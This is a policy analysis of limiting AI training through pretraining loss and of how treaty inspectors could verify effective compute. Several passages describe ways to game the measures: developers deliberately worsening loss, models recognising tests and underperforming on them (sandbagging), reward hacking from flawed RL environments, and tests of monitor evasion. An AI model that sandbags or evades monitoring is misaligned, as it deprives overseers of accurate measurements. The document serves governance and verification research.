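A treaty banning any new model that outperforms a named one needs a measure of performance. The industry's leading candidate is pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on it on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic responded twelve days later with its own loss data. Both companies are discussing a slowdown, which is milder than a pause, but the same kind of limit could serve as a ban.

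### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki thinks of a language model as a compressor of text. Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same task, because a program that can predict which words are likely can store the text in less space. He argues that surprising new capabilities mostly come from better compression, so developers should track compression directly, regardless of how much of the research AI systems do.

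*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki asks developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Further limits would follow.

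Pachocki doesn't give a number for the first limit. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a weakness in a safety limit, but the draft treaty's designers chose 10^24 FLOP despite the same weakness.

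Pachocki also names four problems with the idea, listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Developers' loss figures are hard to compare, loss doesn't correspond to any test people can act on, it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that he told an interviewer "we must establish a stopping point", but that his essay proposes no outside checks. Several of his colleagues replied to critics that OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal yet.

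### Why better algorithms do not weaken a loss limit

Suppose a developer spends raw compute R on a method with a compute-equivalent gain of f. Effective compute is R × f, so the scaling law becomes

L = E + A·(R × f)^(-α).

A limit on loss is therefore a limit on the product R × f. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, the developer reaches the limit with a tenth of the operations and has to stop there. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same developer could keep training up to the cap and end up with ten times the effective compute.

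A limit on training loss accounts for better algorithms by having inspectors compare two losses on the same text. A compute threshold that falls on a schedule relies instead on a guess about the rate of progress, and a limit on effective compute relies on a measurement of the gain. With a loss limit, inspectors don't have to choose an obsolete reference method or extend its curve across several powers of ten, and it doesn't matter whether the gain grows with scale. The limit also accounts for better data, provided the data helps the model predict the text used for the comparison.

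The limit doesn't stop algorithms from improving, though. If efficiency triples every year for three years, developers can reach the limit with 1/27 of the original compute. A hidden run of that size is harder to find, and if governments then lift the limit, the original amount of compute can train a model with 27 times the effective compute. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to capability limits because progress keeps accumulating behind them, and if China stole that progress, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. He would rather restrict the compute that companies use for AI research.

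### The published losses

OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has measured loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

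| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |
| A 2026 model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | – |
| The range Pachocki flags | 0.68–0.70 | – |

These differences look small because loss is a logarithm. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gives the right next token a geometric average probability of about 40%. This probability rises to 47% at a loss of 0.76 and 50% at 0.69, which is in the middle of Pachocki's range.

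Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal one. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Falling from 0.76 to Pachocki's range would take about three years at the earlier rate and five or six months at the later one. Each line is fitted to only a few models, so the exact ratio is less reliable than the finding that the decline sped up.

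A speed-up is the opposite of what the flattening curve of the scaling law predicts for steady growth in compute.

### Why loss began to fall faster

The least dramatic explanation comes from the LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's line bends at that point. On this explanation, once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply a backlog of ordinary human research and also catch up on compute in several quick steps. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which leaves time for a large run of three to four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it,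 but doesn't insist that it is what happened.

The rest of the data fits this account fairly well. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and began to improve steadily with GPT-5.3. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training and reasoning.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tests on code, and newer models train on more code, so they may have improved at predicting code more than at anything else. OpenAI also admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve and takes the data as further evidence that AI capabilities are accelerating.

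It is also unclear why broad capability scores show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR researchers tentatively suggested an explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss scores one prediction at a time, whereas a capability test scores a whole answer, which may follow pages of reasoning. If models steadily got better at long answers while loss stood still, capability could have followed a smooth trend even though loss did not.

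The implications for a pause depend heavily on which explanation is right. A compute cap would have prevented any part of the fall that came from larger runs, and any part that came from using up a backlog of research can't be repeated. If better methods caused most of the fall, it would have continued under a cap, and the estimates of efficiency growth behind the current proposals may be too low. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would do much to settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

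### Converting loss to effective compute

If the scaling law holds, two losses are enough to calculate a ratio of effective compute. Subtract the floor E from each loss, divide the higher result by the lower, and raise the answer to the power 1/α:

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α).

OpenAI has published neither α nor E for its code, so any values are illustrative. Take α = 0.1 and the step from GPT-4's 0.91 to the later model's 0.76:

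1. If E is 0.5, the distance to the floor shrinks from 0.41 to 0.26, a ratio of 1.58. Raised to the tenth power, this gives about 95.
2. If E is 0.3, the distance shrinks from 0.61 to 0.46, a ratio of 1.33. Raised to the tenth power, this gives about 17.

The same two measurements therefore imply that effective compute grew 95-fold or 17-fold, depending on the assumed loss floor, which nobody has observed. Changing α as well makes the range absurdly wide, as the next table shows for the same drop in loss.

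| Illustrative exponent α | Floor at 0.3 | Floor at 0.5 | Floor at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 280 | 9,000 | 560,000 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 95 | 750 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 27 |

A developer could narrow this range by fitting the curve to a series of its own smaller runs that all use the same method. But the 2022 and 2026 models used different methods, and a new method can change the exponent. The conversion then gives the compute the old method would have needed, and has the same problems as any extrapolation of a reference curve.

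The uncertainty grows as loss approaches the floor. With α at 0.1, reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.69, a step less than half the size of the previous one, would take 23 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.5 and 5 times if it is 0.3.

METR's two slopes are just as hard to convert into annual growth in effective compute. With α = 0.1 and a floor of 0.5, a fall of 0.022 a year near a loss of 0.9 means that effective compute grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and a fall of 0.156 a year near 0.8 means a factor of about 180. With a floor of 0.3, the factors are 1.4 and 23. All four include growth in raw compute, so they aren't rates of algorithmic progress. Even so, the early figures, 1.7 and 1.4, are lower than most estimates for algorithms alone, which suggests that either OpenAI did neglect pretraining or the illustrative constants are wrong.

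A treaty enforced by measuring loss should therefore not set its limit at "ten times GPT-4's effective compute". If it instead bans any loss below that of a named model, no one has to convert loss into effective compute. The loss floor would still matter to whoever sets the limit, because it determines how much effective compute a small error in the measured loss represents.

### Comparing one developer with another

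OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, in their own units. Kaplan says that outsiders can compare the shapes of the two loss curves but not their heights. A common limit on training loss would require loss values that are comparable across companies.

Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are the easiest problem to fix. Suppose two companies' models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's tokenizer makes many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic's models earlier even if they predicted text no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the difference. As OpenAI's staff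 replied, such an adjustment would be easy.

The same issue may affect OpenAI's own series, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published chart doesn't correct for this change. If it doesn't, and the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, the chart understates the progress between those two models.

Choosing the text is much harder. OpenAI uses its private code because no outsider has published it, so the training data shouldn't contain copies. A model that had memorised the test would have a misleadingly low loss. In the notes titled *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff call their monorepo, the single store of code shared across the company, their best held-out test, and joke that a model "is its monorepo loss". But a developer who owns the test can also choose which files go into it. If OpenAI shared the code with Anthropic so that both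 could use the test, it would reveal trade secrets, and the code could end up in Anthropic's training data.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, avoided contamination by using text written after every tested model's training data ended. He collected nine datasets of web pages, code and miscellaneous material, and normalised loss so that the tokenizer didn't matter. Results for the three kinds of text were closely correlated, which weakens Ord's objection to testing on code, though individual datasets agreed less well. A treaty body could use the same method, but it would have to collect new text regularly and remeasure the reference model each time, since one month's text may be harder to predict than another's.

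Even with a clean test, training data affects loss in ways that have little to do with general ability, which is why Patel and Han used benchmark scores instead. A model trained mostly on virology papers might predict computer code badly enough to stay above the limit and still be dangerous. It would help to set separate limits for several subjects and ban any model whose loss falls below one of them. But each additional limit would catch more harmless specialized models, such as a small model that predicts contracts very well.

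### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's loss curve in response. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to internal models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model's loss is far below that of the models before it. There is now public evidence that both OpenAI and Anthropic have models stronger than the ones they sell, so they would already have crossed a limit set at the level of the best public model.

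Kaplan calls training loss an excellent research tool that developers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica observes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that models have advanced in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as loss has fallen. Kaplan's three objections are to using loss as a limit.

**Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning.** GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores rise from 127 to 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower score, so a limit on how low loss may go would have blocked the weaker model first. Pachocki agrees that reasoning before an answer doesn't lower loss. A ban needs to limit a model's maximum capability, but Kaplan concludes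 that loss usually indicates only the minimum.

**Developers can make loss look worse.** A loss limit gives developers a reason to make their score worse, which is easier than inflating a score on an ordinary benchmark. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan warns that a developer could change its training so that loss worsens while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. Both Ivanov and Larsen et al. give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any word containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

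A developer could also use a milder trick, making the model reserve 5% of its probability for a token that never occurs. Every real token would then get 95% of its former probability, and loss would rise by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05. The developer could undo the change after the test. With α = 0.1 and a loss floor of 0.5, even this small increase would make a model with a loss of 0.76 appear to have a sixth of its true effective compute. An inspector who saw the model's probabilities would catch this trick at once, but there are surely subtler ones.

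Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most measures unless a developer sabotages it. That may be enough reassurance for a voluntary agreement between companies that want it to work, but rival states negotiating a treaty have to assume that somebody will sabotage the loss.

**A loss limit pushes effort into reinforcement learning.** Companies that couldn't lower loss further would train smaller base models and put more work into the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan thinks this may be the more dangerous path, because training that rewards high scores can teach a model to get them in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks models practise on, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Anthropic has a commercial interest in not being held to a rival's measure, but its warning is more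 credible because it admits a fault in its own training.

### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov's study gives the best available estimate of how much capability progress would continue under a limit on training loss. It covers 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss, which together explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

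About 52% of the progress, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%, happened without any fall in loss. Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because the open developers in the study were free to improve pretraining as well. Under a limit, they would move their money and staff to post-training, and progress that doesn't depend on lower loss would probably speed up. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

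Halving the speed of AI progress would be a respectable result for a policy of slowing down. Larsen and colleagues examine a simple version of the loss limit, in which nobody trains a model with lower loss for at least a few months. They consider it good but weaker than other proposals, and would include it in a larger set of rules. For a pause that has to last decades, half speed would be a failure, and the limit would need a companion rule for post-training, like the draft treaty's cap of 10^23 FLOP. That cap counts operations, so better algorithms would weaken it as they weaken other compute thresholds.

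### Kaplan's alternative

A few days before Anthropic's reply, Mowshowitz complained that the company preferred capability tests but had failed to name a concrete measure. Kaplan then named three. He would keep sharing loss data and add:

- a capability score for finished models, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it;
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

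Outside auditors would work within the companies and check the results on models the public can't use. Kaplan suggests that scrutiny from regulators might also deter companies from gaming loss. The measures would support Amodei's proposed waiting period and follow from Kaplan's main worry, AI that improves itself without human oversight.

Measures of capability and research speed cover what loss leaves out, and they are probably the better plan for companies that intend to keep building, but they would be hard to use in a ban. Capability can be scored only once a model is finished, which is too late. A model that recognises a test can also underperform on it, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests. Research speed is even harder to measure, and METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the method of analysis. Measures this uncertain can justify a closer look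 at a company, but two rival governments would struggle to agree from them that one had broken a treaty.

### When the number becomes available

A developer can calculate in advance how many operations a training run will use, but it can only forecast the loss. The forecasts are often good, and in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff describe predictable test loss as a defining feature of their approach. But the developer makes these forecasts by fitting a curve to its own smaller runs with the same method, so an inspector who doubted one would have to repeat those runs.

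During training, loss falls gradually, so inspectors could test the model at intervals and stop the run when it reached the limit. But developers commonly make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of a run, and loss then drops faster. A model that seems comfortably above the limit nine tenths of the way through may finish below it. The rule would need a margin for this, or a requirement to test a copy of the model after briefly training it with the smaller adjustments.

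A loss limit can't replace a compute cap, because measuring loss requires access to the model, and nobody outside a secret project has that access. Outsiders can, however, estimate operations from the number of chips and how long they have been running. The two limits work better together, with a FLOP cap to limit what anyone could train in secret and a loss limit on declared runs below that cap. As algorithms improved, declared runs would reach the loss limit well before the FLOP cap. The FLOP cap would still have to fall over time, because a hidden project also benefits from better algorithms and submits nothing for testing.

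## How a verifier could measure effective compute

Lowering a compute cap at the right speed requires measuring how efficient training has become. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method, so inspectors would have to establish how many operations a run used and how much more each operation achieved than it would have with the reference method. The main difficulty in counting operations is getting access to the chips. Measuring the gain is harder, and the proposals for it are less developed.

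### Counting the operations

In their report for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues compare the two usual ways to count training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve. Utilisation is typically 20 to 60% when training language models. The other uses the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

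If inspectors know only that 1,000 H100s trained a model for 30 days, they can't tell whether the run exceeded the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed in the treaty's 16-bit format, the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At 20 to 60% of that speed, the total would be between 5 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^24. The developer's utilisation logs would narrow this range. Even without the logs, inspectors could tell that a 16-bit run shorter than 11.7 days was below the limit, because the chips would need that long even at peak speed. In an 8-bit format the chips run about twice as fast, so they could reach the limit in about half that time.

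The two methods usually agree within a factor of two. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare both figures with a third estimate based on energy use, and treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This test would catch only crude under-reporting. They acknowledge that comparing a developer's figures with each other can't reliably expose fraud, and that a direct check needs access to the hardware.

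Cloud companies could provide some of this evidence, since they already record their customers' use of chips for billing. Their records give an upper bound on the size of a training run. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate. Inspectors under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could gather evidence more easily, because they would have continuous access to declared sites, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

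The treaty also has to define which operations count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If a developer repeated the whole forward calculation, the chips would perform about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The draft counts operations performed, so it would presumably include the repeats, although they don't make the model more capable.

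### Accounting for the rest of the chips

A correct count for one declared run doesn't rule out other work in the same data centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore treat checking declared work and checking for undeclared work as separate tasks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what every chip did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

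Inspectors would need very complete records. A site with 1,000 H100s has about 8.8 million chip-hours a year. At full speed, 10^24 FLOP takes 281,000 of them, or 3.2%, so inspectors would have to account for almost 97% of the chips' time. At a site with 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for all but 0.03%. Whenever the treaty body lowered the cap, the share of time that could go unaccounted for would shrink in proportion.

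Sensors could help a verifier check what operators declare. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, showed on a single chip that an external current sensor can distinguish training from the work the chip's operator has declared. The sensor identifies the kind of work, but it doesn't count operations or show how efficient the training method is.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more exact count. A secure processor would accompany each AI chip and attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the model's random starting values and add up the computation. The system would have to track where each operation went to avoid counting any twice. Nobody has yet fitted such processors to the world's AI chips, so a treaty that began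 soon would have to rely on inspectors and logs.

Undeclared sites are a separate problem. Erben and colleagues suggest that governments require cloud companies to identify large customers, require chip sellers to report large sales, and keep a map of known clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific facilities.

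Inspectors can't measure the algorithmic gain in a training run they don't know about, because they have no code, data or model to test. The treaty body would have to assume a multiplier for hidden runs, and the cautious choice is the gain from the best method that anyone might plausibly have.

### Fixing the multiplier by rule

Inspectors wouldn't need to measure the gain for each run if the treaty froze the training methods, as the draft does with its list of approved techniques. If the list contains only methods that existed when the treaty began, the treaty body can measure the gain from the best known combination once and use it for every approved run.

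Inspectors need to see everything that goes into a training run. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, developers must submit their code, which inspectors check against the list. Inspectors also agree with the developer on small changes it may make during the run, and the developer must report each one. The treaty body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a halt if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also refuse the run if the developer doesn't give staff enough access to the data.

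Scher proposes that an AI system screen the code so that people don't have to read all of it. The system would report only findings that matter for compliance, such as a new training algorithm. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. The tools would need adapting, and inspectors would need assurance that the screening AI was competent and that the developer had submitted all the relevant code. This mechanism has the highest priority of the twelve that Scher lists for declared organisations.

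Before the run starts, the review gives a yes or no and an upper estimate of the gain. It doesn't measure the actual gain, which also depends on how well the developer uses approved methods. A list might narrow the wide spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found within single companies, but some of it would remain because an entry such as "filtering web text" covers both a mediocre filter and an excellent one.

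The gains from listed techniques may overlap, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. If they do, multiplying all the gains together gives a safe upper estimate, but that estimate may be several times too high.

### Measuring the multiplier with small runs

Inspectors could instead measure the gain of each declared recipe before approving a large run:

1. They install the declared recipe and the reference recipe, with their data, on a cluster that both sides trust.
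2. They train models with each recipe at several small budgets and measure the loss on the same sealed text.
3. They fit a curve to each recipe's results.
4. They extend both curves and find how much compute the reference recipe would need to match the proposed run.

In the invented example below, the reference recipe's loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.10. The declared recipe has an exponent of 0.12, so its advantage grows with scale. The gain is the run's effective compute divided by its raw compute.

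| Raw compute (FLOP) | Reference loss above the floor | Declared recipe's loss above the floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.000 | 0.896 | 3.0 |
| 10^21 | 0.794 | 0.680 | 4.8 |
| 10^22 | 0.631 | 0.516 | 7.5 |
| 10^24, extrapolated | 0.398 | 0.297 | 19 |

An inspector who trained only the smallest pair of models would measure a gain of 3 and report an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a run at the treaty's limit. The correct figure is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, over six times higher. With all three pairs, the inspector would see the gain rise by a factor of about 1.6 for every tenfold increase in compute, and could extend that trend to the limit.

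The extrapolation is still sensitive to small errors. Suppose the inspector measures the declared recipe's loss above the floor 1% too high at 10^20 FLOP and 1% too low at 10^22. The fitted line is too steep, and the estimated gain at the limit rises from 19 to about 26. If the errors are reversed, it falls to 14. A wrong value for the floor would add to the error. One more pair of runs at 10^23 FLOP would shorten the extrapolation for the declared recipe to a factor of ten, but the pair would use a fifth as much compute as the run under review. The inspector would still have to extrapolate the reference curve to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, far more compute than the treaty allows inspectors to use in a training run.

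The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows even faster with scale than the gain in this example. Using a recent reference would reduce the problem. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one built from 2017 components and found nearly identical scaling exponents, so a constant gain would have been a good approximation for that pair.

The small runs show what the submitted recipe can do, but inspectors also have to check that the developer used it in the large run. They could take saved copies of the model from two points in the run, repeat the training between them and compare the results. They can't expect to get the same model by repeating the whole run, because two honest runs of one procedure from different random starting points end with different, equally valid parameters (*SciCheck*, 2026). *SciCheck* therefore tests whether a run looks like a genuine product of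 the declared procedure, using a threshold that will sometimes reject honest developers or accept dishonest ones.

Small re-runs also miss most of what happens after pretraining. A model trained with 10^20 FLOP may be too weak to solve the problems used in reinforcement learning, so inspectors couldn't use it to estimate how much a larger model would gain from training on them. For post-training, inspectors would have to rely on the approved list and on tests of the full-sized model.

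### Testing the model itself

Tests on finished or partly trained models need much less disclosure. Inspectors need to be able to run the model, and they need test material that the developer has never seen. They first train models of several sizes with a reference recipe and record their scores. They then test the developer's model and estimate its effective compute as the amount of compute the reference recipe would need to reach the same score.

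Erben and colleagues suggest similar reasoning for a different purpose, estimating the compute used to train a model. Scaling laws predict performance from compute, so a regulator could work backwards from a benchmark score without asking for technical secrets. They mention spot checks on models that developers declare to be well below the threshold. The method could also expose an undeclared run if somebody released the resulting model.

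A verifier can infer raw compute from a model's performance only if the model's training method is as efficient as the reference method. Suppose a developer declares 10^24 FLOP and the model performs like a reference model trained with 5 × 10^24. The developer may have used five times the declared compute, or a method that is five times as efficient. To enforce a cap on raw compute, inspectors would need the chip records to tell these cases apart. They could enforce a cap on effective compute without an exact count of operations, because both cases have the same effective compute.

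The draft treaty provides for such tests on any model from a declared run. The treaty body's officials would carry them out at its own facilities or at monitored sites, mainly to decide whether the thresholds needed to change. The tests can cover gains from better data and post-training, which re-runs of pretraining would largely miss. Like other capability tests, they come late and can miss some of a model's abilities. Scher writes that nobody can yet establish an upper bound on what an AI model can do.

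### Looking for capability that nobody can explain

Inspectors could use the same tests to look for violations. If a treaty limits both compute and research, models should stop getting much better, so an unexpected improvement suggests that somebody has made progress on compute, algorithms or data. Scher includes this kind of testing among 28 mechanisms for verifying research restrictions and considers it useful where inspectors have little insight into how developers work.

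The treaty body would need a record of how models trained with approved methods usually score at each level of compute. Suppose models trained with 10^23 FLOP have scored between 40 and 50 on a sealed test, and a new model declared at the same compute scores 65. Inspectors would examine its code and data, interview the staff and check the chip records. The high score could come from a forbidden technique or undeclared compute, but also from unusually well-chosen training text or a test that happened to suit the model.

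A surprising score justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a violation, because researchers still can't reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it. If ordinary models differ in efficiency by a factor of ten or more, an alarm set at three times the expected effective compute would mostly flag honest developers, and one set at thirty times would go off too late. Inspectors also need access to the model, so they can't use this method to find a project that stays secret. Scher ranks the method eleventh of the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations.

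### Data is the hardest part to check

A developer's training code is short enough for inspectors to review closely, but the training data is far too large. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 1.8 trillion tokens. Inspectors could confirm where the files came from and how large they were, and could read samples, but they would learn much less about why one collection trains a better model than another. Gundlach and colleagues found the published estimates for data so uncertain that they excluded them from their total.

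Scher suggests that a treaty could limit the amount of machine-written text, name the models allowed to write it, or restrict the subjects it covers. Inspectors could check the amount with software that detects machine-written text, though Erben and colleagues doubt this would be easy.

A simpler rule would allow training only on listed datasets that inspectors have already examined. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how to check this with hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data files. The hardware could record the hashes during training, and if they match those of the listed files, the developer used the listed data. The rule would be easy to apply to old web text, but it would be a burden for a hospital with new patient records, and inspectors would have to examine every addition to the list.

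Inspectors could also measure the value of new data by using the reference recipe to train one model on the listed data and another on the developer's data. The results would probably overstate the gain from the new data at the treaty's limit, because poor text harms small models more than large ones, but for a ban, overstating the gain is safer than understating it.

### Trade secrets

A company that submits its training recipe for inspection may be giving it to its strongest foreign rival. To limit this risk, the draft treaty requires that inspectors view the data under supervision, that the system log their access, and that they take no files or storage devices away. But it also requires the treaty body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering, and inspectors from both countries review the code in any case. An American company's training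 methods would therefore be secret from the public but not from the Chinese government, and a Chinese company's would be secret from the public but not from the US government.

Disclosing a training recipe to the verifier would be easier to accept once there is an approved list, since a recipe that uses only listed techniques contains fewer secrets. Starting the list would be harder, because leading companies already have unpublished methods, and the treaty body would have to learn about them before it could approve or reject them. A company could keep a method secret by not using it in any monitored run, but it would lose the method's benefit.

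Baker and colleagues propose using physically secured clusters that both sides have vetted to analyse sensitive material and release only the results. Running the small comparisons on such a cluster would let inspectors see the fitted curves without seeing the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a mutually trusted computing facility "a tall order". For tests of finished models, it describes chips with a protected mode that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's secrets from the other. Nvidia already sells chips with such a mode, but they may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

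The hardware count requires developers to disclose the least. Erben and colleagues recommend it as the main method for regulators partly because chip-hours and utilisation are less sensitive than a model's design and data.

### Who keeps the reference recipe

The draft treaty has no reference recipe, because it caps operations and freezes methods instead of calculating effective compute. Its technical body maintains the approved list, so it would be the natural choice to maintain a recipe too. The recipe should be public, so that American and Chinese specialists can each run it and confirm the published curve.

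Governments would need to agree on tuning before the treaty began, because it can change a model's performance substantially. Gundlach and colleagues materially improved their LSTM's loss by turning off dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, and found that one layer worked better than two. Governments could let teams from both countries tune the recipe with a fixed amount of compute, then adopt the best version and freeze it.

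Either country's veto over the technical body's decisions would help here by keeping the reference, and so the measurements, consistent. With the approved list, either country could veto a risky addition, but it could also veto the removal of a technique that had proved unexpectedly powerful. The draft doesn't mention the approved list among the things the Director-General may change in an emergency.

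The reference recipe would eventually be too weak for a useful comparison. If methods improved tenfold a year despite the treaty, then after three years the reference would need 10^27 FLOP to match a run of 10^24. The treaty body could introduce a newer reference, measure its gain over the old one, and multiply that by a run's gain over the newer one. But the errors would multiply too. If each of three multiplied gains were too low by a factor of 1.5, the result would be too low by a factor of 3.4.

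### Disputing a finding

Under the draft, a government that suspects a violation notifies the other party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can ask the technical body to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The council can also order an inspection of a suspected site, which must open within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

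Five days is enough to repeat the six small runs in the worked example. They use 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP in total, which 1,000 H100s at half speed could finish in about 13 hours. If two governments disagree about a measured loss, they can watch the runs together and compare the results. They can't settle a disagreement about the extrapolation this way, because the run needed to test it would be illegal. The treaty should therefore specify the formula for the curve, the range of runs used to fit it and how to treat uncertainty, so that two teams with the same measurements get the same answer.

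The timing of a dispute affects who benefits from a deadlock. Inspectors from both countries must approve a large run before it starts, so an unresolved dispute stops the run. After the run, the developer already has the model. The council acts by consensus, and the draft has no exception for a member accused of a violation, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. This is a reason to measure the recipe before the run, even though testing the finished model would be more accurate.

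### What exists now and what accuracy a cap needs

According to Baker and colleagues, many verification technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work need much less preparation. The table shows the state of the methods for measuring effective compute.

| Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting operations from chips, time and utilisation | Developers can do it; outsiders depend on records or site access |
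| Identifying training from a chip's electric current | Laboratory experiments |
| Repeating parts of a declared run | Research methods; no cluster that rival states both trust |
| Hardware receipts | Proposed |
| List of approved techniques | Proposed in the draft treaty |
| Comparing recipes in small runs | Researchers and developers do it; no agreed procedure for inspectors |
| Testing models on unseen material | Outside evaluators do it when companies cooperate |
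| Flagging unexplained capability | Tests exist, but reliable predictions to compare them with do not |

If an inspector underestimates effective compute by a factor of k, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the error hides ln(k)/ln(g) years of progress.

| Effective compute understated by | 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| a factor of 1.4 | 10 months | 4 months | 2 months |
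| a factor of 2 | 21 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| a factor of 6 | 53 months | 20 months | 9 months |

A twofold error is probably acceptable, because the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is itself a best guess and nobody knows whether a run twice as large would be dangerous. But a sixfold error, like the one in the worked example, would use up much of the safety margin between the limit and the best existing models.

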